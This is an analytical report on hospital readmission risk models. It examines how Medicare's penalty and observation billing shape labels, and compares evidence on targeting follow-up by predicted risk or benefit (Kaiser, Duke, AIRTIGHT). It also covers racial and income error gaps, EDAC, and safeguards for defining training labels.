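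For Medicare Advantage, the relevant date is August 2025, when CMS published the final rule. If hospitals are reacting to the penalty, they should admit a smaller share of returning Medicare Advantage patients after that date, and the drop should be larger than for patients in traditional Medicare. The drop should appear for returns within 30 days of discharge but not for those in the following month. The test is imperfect because the plans also influence status decisions and some hospitals adopted status software in the same period.

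For sepsis, the date is July 2026, so the first months of data are only now accumulating. Researchers would also have to look at the first stays, because a hospital might record another main diagnosis, such as pneumonia, for some patients who had sepsis. That would change who is in the sepsis group before anyone is readmitted.

A hospital can run its own version of either test if it saves the scores from a copy of its predictor that it doesn't retrain, since the comparison needs fixed predictions. If counted readmissions among Medicare Advantage patients fall below the number predicted while all acute returns stay in line with earlier experience, the hospital is admitting fewer of the patients who come back. If both fall, fewer patients are coming back, possibly because of better care or healthier patients. If neither changes, that is evidence against the idea that the penalty shifts patients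 into observation.

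## Who receives help when hospitals act on the scores?

Duke matched its cutoff for a red score to staff capacity, about a quarter of patients, and expected doctors to discuss every red patient with a case manager. Gallagher and colleagues list the help that general medicine teams could then arrange:

- a referral to intensive case management after discharge
- a follow-up visit within seven days
- a pharmacist's review of the patient's medications before discharge
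- a phone call within 48 hours of discharge

Epic's software allowed only one set of cutoffs for the whole health system, and general medicine patients score higher than surgical ones. The published error rates imply that 37% to 39% of general medicine patients had red scores, compared with 13% to 15% of surgical patients. The teams that used the score therefore had about one and a half times as many red patients as Duke had planned for.

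Many patients without a red score also got help. At Duke's main hospital, staff recorded some form of help for 66% of general medicine patients, so at least a quarter of these patients had a yellow or green score and got help. The most common form was transportation (48%), followed by referral to a nursing facility (19%) and home health visits (17%). Only about 1% went to Duke's outpatient case management service. The average score was 22.5 among patients who got help and 19.3 among those who did not, a smaller gap than we would expect if the score decided who got help.

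The timing of a score also affects whom staff can reach. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) simulated a staff member choosing the eight highest-risk patients on each working day from 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital. LACE gives a score only on the day of discharge, so a staff member who works only on Mondays can choose only from patients who leave on a Monday. Of the patients chosen this way, 91 later return through the emergency department. A regression model with a slightly lower AUC (0.728, against 0.737 for LACE) gives scores from the end of surgery, and with it the same staff member reaches 155 such patients. On a Monday-to-Friday schedule, the gap narrows to 502 patients with the regression model and 456 with LACE.

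The simulation then assumes that help prevents 10% of these returns, whoever the patient is. If help works better for some patients than for others, a hospital can reach more of the patients who will return and still prevent fewer returns.

### High risk and high benefit

The benefit of help to a patient, also called the treatment effect, is a difference between two risks:

benefit = risk of readmission without help − risk of readmission with help

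Suppose a hospital has 100 places in a follow-up program and 100 patients of each of the following kinds.

| Patients | Risk without help | Risk with help | Readmissions prevented per 100 helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced heart failure, already under close care | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Pneumonia, with several confusing new prescriptions | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Knee replacement, with family at home | 6% | 5% | 1 |

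If the hospital assigned places by a perfectly accurate risk score, it would give them all to the heart failure patients and prevent two readmissions, whereas giving them to the pneumonia patients would prevent ten.

Ranking patients by risk would be right if help cut everyone's risk by the same proportion. A 10% cut lowers a 60% risk by six percentage points and a 30% risk by three. Higher-risk patients benefit less than lower-risk patients only when the proportional cut shrinks steeply enough as risk rises, as in the table. A hospital can't tell from its predictor whether this happens, because its records show each past patient's outcome either with help or without it, but not both.

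In *Preventing hospital readmissions*, Steventon and Billings (2017) urged hospitals to consider "impactibility", meaning how much help can change a patient's outcome, as well as predicted risk. Nine years later, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) began *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, which presents a new model from Taiwan, by warning that ranking patients by risk does not identify who will benefit.

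### Kaiser's Transitions Program

Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California introduced the same follow-up program between January 2016 and May 2017. At 6 a.m. on the day a patient is due to leave, software estimates the chance that the patient will die or have a non-elective readmission within 30 days. Patients at 25% or more get a bedside visit from a case manager, a call within two days of getting home, an appointment with a primary care doctor and weekly calls. Patients at 45% or more, and those without social support, get more frequent calls. The doctor decides on any follow-up for patients below 25%.

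*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 1.54 million stays from 2010 to 2018. In a difference-in-differences analysis with patients below the cutoff as the comparison group, the program was associated with a drop in readmissions of 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) among the patients assigned to it. A second analysis compared patients just above the cutoff with patients just below it, who should be nearly alike, and found a drop of 2.7 points. Deaths did not change overall. They fell by 0.7 points near the cutoff, but the confidence interval reaches zero.

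The two methods are vulnerable to different errors, so their agreement is good evidence that the program worked. A shift from readmission to observation stays probably doesn't explain the drop either, because the study's overall readmission rate, 12.4%, matches Kaiser's rate for inpatient and observation returns combined, not its lower rate for inpatient returns alone.

Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* reports that the first attempt to reach patients succeeded for only 35.7% of them. If the whole effect came from those patients, their readmission risk must have fallen by about seven percentage points, from roughly 27%. That would be a large reduction for phone calls to achieve, though later calls, bedside visits and doctors' appointments may have helped the other patients.

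### Estimating who gained

Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, used the same stays to ask whether Kaiser was helping the right patients. Their method, a causal forest, grows 8,000 decision trees that sort patients into small groups by age, severity of illness, length of stay and other traits. An ordinary decision tree looks for divisions that separate patients who return from patients who don't. A causal forest looks for divisions that make the effect of help differ as much as possible between groups. Within each final group, it calculates

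effect = readmission rate with help − readmission rate without help

so a negative number means that help prevented readmissions. It uses one part of the data to form the groups and another to measure the effects, which makes it less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones. The patients without help included high-risk patients from before the program, to whom the researchers gave scores retrospectively.

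The estimated effect was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank toward zero above that. For hypothetical heart failure patients aged 50 and 80, it ranged from a reduction of 6.0 points to an increase of 2.5 points. The increases were among the patients who were sickest when they left the hospital.

Such an increase doesn't necessarily mean that patients were harmed. Case managers tell patients which symptoms they should return for, and some of the extra returns may have been necessary. Medicare would still count them against a hospital when calculating its penalty. Marafino and colleagues point out that in fiscal 2016 a hospital could lose at most 3.0% of its payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths.

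They then projected what would happen if Kaiser chose patients by estimated benefit. They divided patients into 20 bands of predicted risk and selected the same share from each band, taking the patients with the largest estimated benefit.

| Who gets help | Patients helped a year | Readmissions prevented a year | Patients helped per readmission prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 25% or more (Kaiser's rule) | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
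| Top 10% of each band by estimated benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% of each band | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% of each band | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

According to the paper's summary, the approach could prevent "nearly four times as many" readmissions, but only if hospitals also help two and a half times as many patients. If they help the same number of patients, the projected number of prevented readmissions doubles.

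Even the doubling is doubtful, because it depends mostly on patients whom Kaiser had not assigned to the program. Patients below the cutoff accounted for 83% of stays and 63% of readmissions, so they would make up most of the new group. The forest estimated their response from patients who had higher scores but resembled them in some traits. The main check was that the estimates for patients above the cutoff added up to about the same total as an earlier analysis, which does not test the estimates for patients below it. Selecting 20% of every band gives a group with about the average readmission rate, 12.4%. Preventing one readmission per 16 patients would therefore eliminate about half of the group's readmissions, whereas the 2021 evaluation found a reduction of about a tenth.

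### The randomized test of predicted benefit

In May 2022 Kaiser began randomly assigning patients to the program or usual care if they were below the 25% cutoff but a new score identified them as likely to benefit. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) report that, among 9,959 patients at 19 hospitals, 7.7% of the program group and 8.2% of the usual-care group were readmitted within 30 days. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, from a decrease of 1.6 percentage points to an increase of 0.6.

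At face value, Kaiser had to refer about 200 patients to prevent one readmission, and more than 60 even at the favorable end of the interval. The projection was 16 to 23. The comparison isn't exact, because Kaiser used a simpler model for the new score and excluded frequently hospitalized patients from the analysis. Case managers also closed some referrals, and some patients declined to take part. But an analysis limited to patients who were likely to enroll found nearly the same gap, 7.3% against 7.7%.

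The paper gives more weight to a fall in the ratio of actual to expected readmissions among such patients, from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. The ratio was 0.81 afterwards, when Kaiser referred everyone eligible. The program can explain little of this fall, because patients in usual care did almost as well as those in the program, and referring everyone brought no further improvement.

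The trial also could not have shown that choosing patients by benefit works better than choosing them by risk, because it included only patients selected using the new score. A test of the score itself would need to randomize low-ranked patients as well, to see whether they gained less.

### Results at other hospitals

*Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)* is a more typical test of help guided by a risk score. A neural network with 71 inputs scored patients at two hospitals in Charlotte, North Carolina, and patients were eligible if their scores fell in the range where more than 20% are readmitted. Staff capacity again limited referrals, which the protocol capped at 30 a day, or fewer when the team was busy. The program offered a clinic, a pharmacist, home visits by paramedics with a doctor on video, and at least weekly contact for 30 days. The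 researchers compared 935 patients referred to the program with 941 in usual care.

| Within 30 days | Referred to the program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any unplanned return, inpatient or observation | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Inpatient return | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Observation return | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Emergency department visit | 12.5% | 10.6% |

None of these differences was significant. The difference in hospital returns came mostly from observation stays, which Medicare does not count as readmissions, so there would have been almost no difference by Medicare's measure.

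Only 25.2% of the referred patients took part, far below the 90% the researchers had planned for. Among participants, 10.6% were readmitted, which looks like a reduction of about a third, but patients who keep appointments may differ from those who don't. An analysis that allowed for this estimated a 4.0-point reduction among participants, with a confidence interval from a 17.0-point reduction to a 9.1-point increase. The AIRTIGHT team's interim abstract had been much more encouraging, comparing a 5.6% readmission rate in the program with the 12% expected after risk adjustment. A hospital that judges its program against predicted risk can make the same mistake, crediting the program with the good results of patients who chose to join it.

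Sepsis patients seemed to do especially well, with 7.9% of those referred returning, compared with 16.3% in usual care. This difference is probably due to chance, because only about 27% of the referred sepsis patients took part, and their risk would have had to fall by more than 30 percentage points to produce the difference across everyone referred.

Two trials in Singapore focused on the highest-risk patients. In *Transitional care for the highest risk patients*, which used LACE to exclude people at lower risk, 28.5% of patients in the program returned, compared with 33.4% in usual care. The trial was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. Low, Tan and colleagues (2017) tested a more intensive program in *Applying the Integrated Practice Unit Concept to a Modified Virtual Ward Model* and, according to the AIRTIGHT paper, found a significant reduction of 33%. Kaiser's finding that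 the riskiest patients gained least may therefore reflect its own program, which consists mostly of phone calls, more than high-risk patients in general.

Secondhand reports are more favorable. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* cites a meta-analysis in which decision support based on electronic records cut readmissions by about 17%, and a trial of remote follow-up for advanced cancer that found no difference. Kennedy, in *Predictive Analytics Tool Identifies Readmission Risk, Reduces Costs*, repeats a claim by Corewell Health in Michigan that its program prevented 200 readmissions and saved $5 million. A hospital's own total is weak evidence, since AIRTIGHT's interim figures were far from its randomized result.

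### Do hospitals favor patients who count toward the penalty?

A hospital trying to reduce its penalty would give its limited help to Medicare patients with the target conditions, and would stop on day 30. Some evidence fits this. The home health company described earlier gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty. The health system that ran AIRTIGHT already had a separate follow-up clinic for heart failure, but it also had services for cancer and sickle cell disease, which are not target conditions. Kaiser's hospitals in Southern California also had a program for heart failure. Baecker, Meyers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure*, studied 26,128 patients there and found that the program as a whole was not associated with fewer returns.

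One program summarized by 2 Minute Medicine also selected patients by insurer. Its comparison group consisted of patients without traditional Medicare, which implies that the program served those who had it. CMS had set the program a target of 20% fewer readmissions, so the restriction may have come from the program's terms rather than the penalty.

The programs guided by scores show no such preference. Duke's score covered all adults, and AIRTIGHT accepted patients with any insurance or none. AIRTIGHT's patients were about 59 years old on average, and only 43% had Medicare. Referred patients who took part were more likely to be uninsured or on Medicaid than those who did not. Kaiser's records identify its Medicare patients by their enrollment in Medicare Advantage, and the penalty did not count Medicare Advantage patients when the Transitions Program began. *Targeted clinical interventions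 for reducing pediatric readmissions* (Pugh, Granger and Lusk, 2021) describes a predictor used to direct help to children.

A different measure influenced Kaiser's test of predicted benefit. Kaiser wanted to lower its result on a readmission measure used to compare health plans, and it trained the new score on the patients that measure covers. The measure excludes people with several admissions in a year. Staff could not tell at discharge which patients the measure would count, so some patients outside it also got help.

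The 30-day limit is easier to document. Kaiser's patients "graduate" from the program 30 days after discharge, and AIRTIGHT's patients moved on to other care at the same point. Both programs last as long as the period over which their hospitals are judged on readmissions. That alone doesn't show that patients lose help they still need, since the risk of returning is highest soon after discharge. AIRTIGHT's two groups also had similar return rates at 60 and 90 days, but the program had little effect in its first month, so it is a poor test of what happens when help stops.

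Staff may favor patients whose readmissions count toward the penalty over others with similar scores, but this remains conjecture. Comparing the total help each group gets would be misleading, because Medicare patients are older and sicker and would get more help even under a neutral rule. *The Thrive Trial* (2026), on a program of home health care after a hospital stay, reports that fewer than 20% of Medicaid patients are referred for such care, but coverage rules and the supply of agencies could explain that without any influence from the penalty. A better test would compare the help given to patients with the same score and similar needs, by insurer and diagnosis. Duke's published figures can't answer the question because they break help down only by type and hospital.

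### Errors by race and income

If a score misses a larger share of returning patients in one group than in another, that group may unintentionally lose help. Wang, Weiner and colleagues looked for such differences in 10.6 million hospital stays in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019 (*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, 2024). They tested LACE, HOSPITAL (without its two laboratory inputs), and CMS's hospital-wide readmission model (both with its original weights and retrained on local data).

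The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model classified as low risk. The false positive rate is the share of non-readmitted patients whom it classified as high risk.

| Model and state | False negatives, White patients | False negatives, Black patients | False positives, White patients | False positives, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
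| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS model, retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| CMS model, retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

In every row, the model missed a larger share of White patients' readmissions and raised more false alarms about Black patients. The false negative rate was also three to seven points higher for patients from higher-income areas than for those from low-income areas. The paper reports the racial gap in false negatives for LACE in Maryland as not significant, which is hard to believe of a nine-point gap among nearly 200,000 readmissions. The income gap for the retrained model in Maryland was also not significant.

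A group with higher average scores will have fewer false negatives and more false positives at a shared cutoff, even if every score is accurate. Black patients in both states had higher scores and more recorded readmissions, so the error rates don't by themselves show that the models underserve White and better-off patients, although they suggest it at face value. The published rates imply that about 24% of the White patients and 25% of the Black patients flagged by LACE in Maryland were readmitted. In Florida, they imply about 27% and 32%. By this measure, if either group needed a lower cutoff in Florida, it was Black patients.

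All these figures count a prediction as correct only if it matches the recorded readmission. Wang and colleagues suggest that White and better-off patients may go to the hospital more readily, even when their risk is low, while Black and low-income patients may put off care they need. If so, some of the "false" alarms about Black patients would be correct warnings about people who got worse at home. Black patients had more chronic illness and longer stays on average, which is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

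Billing could also distort the comparison, because the databases contain only inpatient stays. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 300 in each group return to the hospital. If hospitals admit 90% of the returning patients in one group and 70% in the other, the records will show 730 false alarms in the first group and 790 in the second, even though the model did equally well in both. The false negative rate would not change if hospitals admitted flagged and unflagged patients within a group at the same rate, so it is the less vulnerable of the two measures to this error, but differences in who seeks care could still distort it.

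The gaps in error rates between Black and White patients were smaller at hospitals with a larger share of Black patients. In the Maryland hospitals where that share was highest, both groups had above-average readmission rates, so equal error rates there did not indicate better care. The error rates also can't be used to determine who missed out on help, because the databases don't record what help patients received. A readmission the model failed to predict was a lost opportunity only if help could have prevented it.

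## Would a different target work better?

CMS decides which returns affect a hospital's payments, but the hospital or its software vendor chooses the outcome its readmission predictor learns. A hospital that trains its own model can therefore count observation stays in its label even if Medicare never counts them in the penalty.

### Counting days instead of readmissions

CMS already calculates Excess Days in Acute Care (EDAC), a broader measure than the one in the penalty. Medicare's website for comparing hospitals shows it as "hospital return days", according to NEJM Journal Watch. EDAC adds up the days patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or as readmitted inpatients within 30 days of discharge. It leaves out planned readmissions and counts repeat returns by the same patient.

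CMS's *Quality Measures Fact Sheet* (2020) counts an emergency visit as half a day and rounds observation hours up to the nearest half-day. CMS now rounds both up to whole days, according to HFMA.

| Event within 30 days of discharge | Penalty's count | Days under the 2020 rule | Days under the current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, home the same evening | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Observation for 30 hours | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
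| One unplanned readmission of four days | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Two unplanned readmissions of four days each | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Death at home without a return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(For a new diabetes version, HFMA describes observation as rounding to the nearest whole day, so 30 hours would count as one day.)

CMS then compares each hospital with an average hospital treating the same patients:

excess days per 100 discharges = 100 × (predicted days − expected days) ÷ discharges

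A hospital with 200 heart failure discharges, 260 predicted days and 230 expected days has 15 excess days per 100 discharges. As in the penalty, "predicted" means the hospital's own past results after adjustment.

Counting days removes most of the reward for choosing observation, because two days in a ward count as about two days however the hospital bills them. But inpatient readmission days still mainly drive the score, according to the *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meetings* (2025) from Yale CORE, the research center that developed the diabetes version for CMS. In the Milwaukee data described earlier, 72.7% of returns were inpatient stays, 19.8% were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays. If inpatient stays averaged five days and observation stays two, and each emergency visit counted as one day, inpatient care would account for 91% of the days. EDAC therefore largely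 measures how long readmitted patients stay. One member of Yale CORE's panel would have preferred to weight all three kinds of return equally.

### EDAC's place in Medicare's programs

EDAC is part of a pay-for-reporting program. According to CMS, a hospital that doesn't meet the program's requirements loses a quarter of its annual payment increase. A hospital that meets them loses nothing, however poor its results. The program has long included versions of EDAC for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The fiscal 2027 rule adds Medicare Advantage patients to those three from fiscal 2028 and introduces the diabetes version in fiscal 2029. The rule does not add EDAC to the readmissions penalty formula.

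CMS has considered linking broader measures to payment. In its 2024 request for comment, *Advancing Patient Safety and Outcomes Across the Hospital Quality Programs*, CMS worried that its programs might not give hospitals enough reason to prevent emergency visits and observation stays after discharge. It asked whether to move measures from its reporting programs into its payment programs. Two years later, it added sepsis to the penalty with a measure that counts only inpatient readmissions.

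EDAC has affected payment on a smaller scale. The heart attack version was one component of a quality score in BPCI Advanced, a separate bundled-payment program, and that score could reduce a participant's gain or loss by at most 10%.

CMS couldn't put EDAC directly into the penalty's formula, because the formula needs a ratio and EDAC is a difference in days. CMS would also need versions for COPD, bypass surgery and joint replacement, which an expert panel has already assessed, according to Yale CORE's *EDAC TEP Summary Report*. EDAC would have to replace the readmission measures because, as a member of the diabetes panel pointed out, a program that used both would count each readmission twice.

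### Which hospitals would gain or lose

More than a quarter of hospitals would change penalty status if CMS used EDAC, according to a study of 3,173 hospitals by Wadhera and colleagues that Physician's Weekly describes. That share is substantial because, for a single condition, about half of hospitals are above the median, so even two unrelated measures would classify only about half of hospitals differently. Small and rural hospitals would pay much less under EDAC.

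Adding observation stays without counting days has a smaller effect. In *Hospital Performance Under Alternative Readmission Measures Incorporating Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Parrish and colleagues compared three measures at 2,586 hospitals, using 5.7 million hospitalizations of traditional Medicare patients in 2017.

| What counts | Average 30-day rate |
|---|---|
| Inpatient returns after inpatient stays | 16.6% |
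| Inpatient or observation returns after inpatient stays | 18.5% |
| Inpatient or observation stays, both as first stays and as returns | 17.9% |

Fully including observation stays would move 14.9% of hospitals from better than expected to worse than expected, or the reverse. Many of these hospitals must already have been close to the cutoff. If hospitals' scores follow a bell curve, that much switching implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the two measures, so the rankings would remain broadly similar.

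The change would mostly hurt hospitals that use observation heavily and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients. It is meant to hurt the heavy users, but it's less clearly fair to safety-net hospitals, because their patients may have fewer places to go other than a hospital. The penalty's peer groups would offset some of the harm by comparing safety-net hospitals mainly with one another.

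Changing which patients are counted can also change hospitals' penalties. The University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* reports that hospitals in areas with high Medicare Advantage enrollment faced inflated penalties while CMS used only traditional Medicare data.

The evidence that EDAC measures quality is modest, so its different ranking of hospitals may not be more accurate. Yale CORE put the reliability of the diabetes version at 0.669 for hospitals with at least 25 admissions, so about a third of the variation in scores is noise. The scores were only weakly associated with hospitals' ratings for readmissions and patient experience, though in the expected direction.

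### Objections to penalizing every return

Observation is sometimes the right care for a returning patient. ACPA (2025), a paper from an association of doctors who advise hospitals on patient status, gives chest pain, fainting, new neurological symptoms and uncontrolled pain after surgery as examples. Observing such a patient for 30 hours adds two days to a hospital's EDAC total, while sending the patient home from the emergency department adds only one.

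CMS argues that an unexpected return is bad for the patient wherever the hospital provides the care, and it cites a survey in which Medicare patients paid a median of about $449 out of pocket for observation services. Both sides can be right, because observation can be the correct response to a return that better discharge planning would have prevented. A penalty should depend on whether the hospital could have prevented the return, and neither measure shows this. The editorial *Recalculating Readmissions* (2020) criticizes the existing measure because it doesn't identify avoidable hospitalizations and because hospitals can game it with emergency or observation care.

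A count of days would create other ways to game the measure. A hospital could discharge readmitted patients sooner, or keep patients longer during the first stay, which isn't counted. It could also change the main diagnosis so that a patient falls outside the measured group, a risk raised in Yale CORE's panel. Some ways of lowering the count would help patients, such as giving someone who isn't ready to leave an extra day in the hospital, or arranging an urgent clinic appointment instead of an emergency department visit. The total number of days would not distinguish these from neglect.

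Medicare Advantage adds a data quality problem. Hospitals and other commenters told CMS that the plans' records may be incomplete, and that denials and prior approval affect how much care patients get. CMS replied that its own studies found no significant differences between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare patients. The body that endorsed the heart attack version of the measure was less sure, and asked the developer to examine how the two groups differ in outpatient visits and later hospital use.

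### A label for any acute return

The objection that observation can be good care is much weaker against a label. If a patient goes home after pneumonia and spends a night under observation for breathlessness, the hospital may have handled the return perfectly, but the patient still got worse at home. A hospital choosing whom to call after discharge wants to know about that risk. (If managers also use the label to judge their staff, the objection applies again.)

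A label that counts observation stays along with inpatient returns largely removes the effect of billing. In the earlier example, Patient B was more likely than Patient A to return but less likely to be an inpatient on return. With the broader label, A would score 0.30 and B 0.40, which correctly ranks B as more likely to return. The hospital already has the necessary records for returns to its own wards, so this is the easiest improvement for it to make.

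Emergency visits are harder to classify. A target that excludes them misses patients whom a doctor treats and sends home, but counting every visit gives a sprained ankle the same weight as heart failure. A hospital could use vital signs and laboratory results to count only visits above a set level of severity, but it would need to keep the same threshold every year.

Identifying returns to other hospitals requires insurers' claims or data from a regional exchange. When CMS adopted a measure of blood clots after surgery that uses hospitals' own electronic records, it estimated that about 75% of patients with complications return to the hospital that discharged them. A developer without linked data can't capture the other returns by broadening the label, so a patient with no recorded return may still have gone to another hospital.

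The target could also use a different time window. Acumen's *Outpatient Excess Days in Acute Care (EDAC) Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meeting* (2026) describes a test, for a possible outpatient version of EDAC, of how long a procedure raises a patient's risk. Acumen, a CMS contractor, compared the daily rate of acute care after a procedure with the rate for the same patients during a randomly chosen earlier period. In hospital outpatient departments, the two rates met after 20 days for a group that includes joint and urinary procedures, but after two days for endoscopy. Of 15 panel members who answered a survey, 14 supported using different windows for different procedures.

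A hospital could run a similar test on its own discharges, but the method suits planned procedures better than chronic illness. Heart failure patients often get worse in the weeks before admission. An earlier period that included those weeks would have an unusually high rate of acute care, so the test would produce too short a window.

### Adding deaths to the label

Even a label that counts every acute return treats a patient who dies at home like one who recovers.

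Myers, Camargo and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Post-Discharge Readmission Metrics in Patients with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, studied 11,304 stays for COPD at Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California between 2010 and 2017. Within 30 days of discharge, 17.1% of stays were followed by a non-elective inpatient return, 3.9% by a non-elective observation return and 4.7% by death.

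| Label | Share of stays labeled 1 |
|---|---|
| Inpatient return | 17.1% |
| Inpatient or observation return | 20.0% |
| Inpatient return or death | 20.0% |
| Any of the three | Between 20.0% and 22.9% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Counting deaths adds 2.9 points to the rate of inpatient returns, so 1.8 of the 4.7 points for deaths come from patients who also had an inpatient return. The other 2.9 points, about three-fifths of all deaths, come from patients who would be labeled 0 if the model were trained only on inpatient returns. Counting observation returns also adds 2.9 points, and the total depends on how many patients had an observation return and then died.

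These rates only approximate what Medicare would find, because they are raw rates from one health system and a quarter of the first stays were observation stays. The published confidence intervals, such as 10.4% to 26.5% for inpatient returns, are far too wide for so many stays and may describe differences between hospitals.

Kaiser could find deaths because it both insures and treats its patients. Most hospitals would need to link their records to a death registry or to insurers' data. Without that link, a hospital would mainly learn of deaths that happened in the hospital, so a "return or death" label would omit the deaths at home that it was meant to include.

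Combining the events in one label also gives them equal importance. Suppose patient X has a 20% chance of returning and a 1% chance of dying without a return, while patient Y has a 12% chance of returning and a 6% chance of dying without a return. X scores 21% and Y 18%. If the hospital considers a death three times as important as a return, the scores become 23 and 30, and Y ranks first. It is better to predict returns and deaths separately and combine them afterwards, since staff can then see the weights and change them without retraining the models.

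Some deaths don't reflect a failure of care. In Myers and colleagues' data, 3.6% of patients went to a hospice, and others had probably chosen to limit their treatment. A follow-up program built to prevent readmissions may have little to offer these patients, so staff who prioritize high combined scores could focus on the wrong people. Excluding patients discharged to hospice, as CMS does in its sepsis measure, solves part of this problem.

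### Predicting benefit

The third possible label is how much a patient would benefit from help. No single patient's record shows this, so a developer can estimate it only for groups, using data on similar patients who did and did not receive help.

A randomized trial provides such data, and there is a simple way to turn its results into something a model can learn. If half of the patients get help at random, give each patient a value of

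- +2 if the patient returned without help
- −2 if the patient returned with help
- 0 if the patient did not return

The average value among similar patients then estimates their risk without help minus their risk with it. Suppose 100 of 200 pneumonia patients get help. If 30 of the 100 without help return and 20 of the 100 with help do, the average is (30 × 2 − 20 × 2) ÷ 200 = 0.10, an estimated reduction in risk of ten percentage points. But a patient who returned without help has a value of +2 even if help would have made no difference.

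The estimates need a lot of data. In the earlier example, pneumonia patients gained ten points from help and heart failure patients gained two. A trial would need about 2,100 patients of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a single hospital may take years to treat that many. Records of ordinary care are more plentiful, but staff choose whom to help for reasons the records don't fully show.

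A program's average benefit is not enough to predict which patients it will help. CMS's 2024 request cites a study in which 9.4% of patients who had help from transition nurses were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 18.8% of those who did not. If the two groups were alike at the start, the program worked well, but the figures don't show which patients it worked for. Kaiser's projections of benefit, described in the previous section, were far higher than the benefit found in the trial that followed.

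A hospital that predicts benefit must also choose which outcome to measure. Suppose a program's clinic sends worsening patients to an observation unit instead of a ward. The program would reduce inpatient returns but might not reduce acute returns overall. A benefit model trained on inpatient returns would recommend the program for exactly the patients whose billing it changes. The hospital should therefore choose a sound outcome before estimating benefit.

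### Safeguards for any label

Whatever label a hospital uses, it should write down the definition, including the dates between which each version applied. The definition needs to cover at least the following:

- which first stays enter the data
- whether emergency visits, observation stays and deaths count
- which hospitals' records the developer searched, and for how many days after discharge
- which version of the rule for planned returns applied
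- whether a patient's status comes from the doctor's first order or the final bill

The dates matter because a measure can change while keeping its name. EDAC, for example, went from counting an emergency visit as half a day to counting it as a full day. If a model were trained on days from both periods, patients with emergency visits would appear to have become sicker when only the counting rule had changed. A hospital that buys its model should get the same document from the vendor and ask for a new one with every update.

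The second safeguard is another label, kept for audit and not used to train the current model. A hospital that trains on inpatient returns could use all acute returns plus deaths as its audit label. It should store the underlying events with their times, locations and billing status so that it can rebuild either label if a definition changes. Once a year it could train a test model on the audit label and check how many patients are in the top quarter of predicted risk under both models. If the two groups are nearly the same, the choice of label makes little practical difference at that hospital. If many patients are in only one group, staff can read their charts to see whom the current model is missing.

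Changes in payment rules should prompt a review even if they aren't about readmissions. Since January 2026, Medicare's Transforming Episode Accountability Model has held participating hospitals responsible for the cost of whole episodes of care for bypass surgery, joint replacement and three other kinds of surgery. A similar program for joint replacement becomes mandatory nationwide in January 2028. Both programs give hospitals a reason to treat a returning surgical patient in a cheaper setting.

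The review should follow discharge dates, which often come long before the payment year. The diabetes version of EDAC first applies in fiscal 2029 but covers discharges from July 2025 through June 2027, and more than half of that period had passed when CMS published the rule. If inpatient returns after joint replacement fall in 2028 while the rate measured by the audit label stays the same, the hospital should have someone read a sample of the charts before it retrains on the new records.
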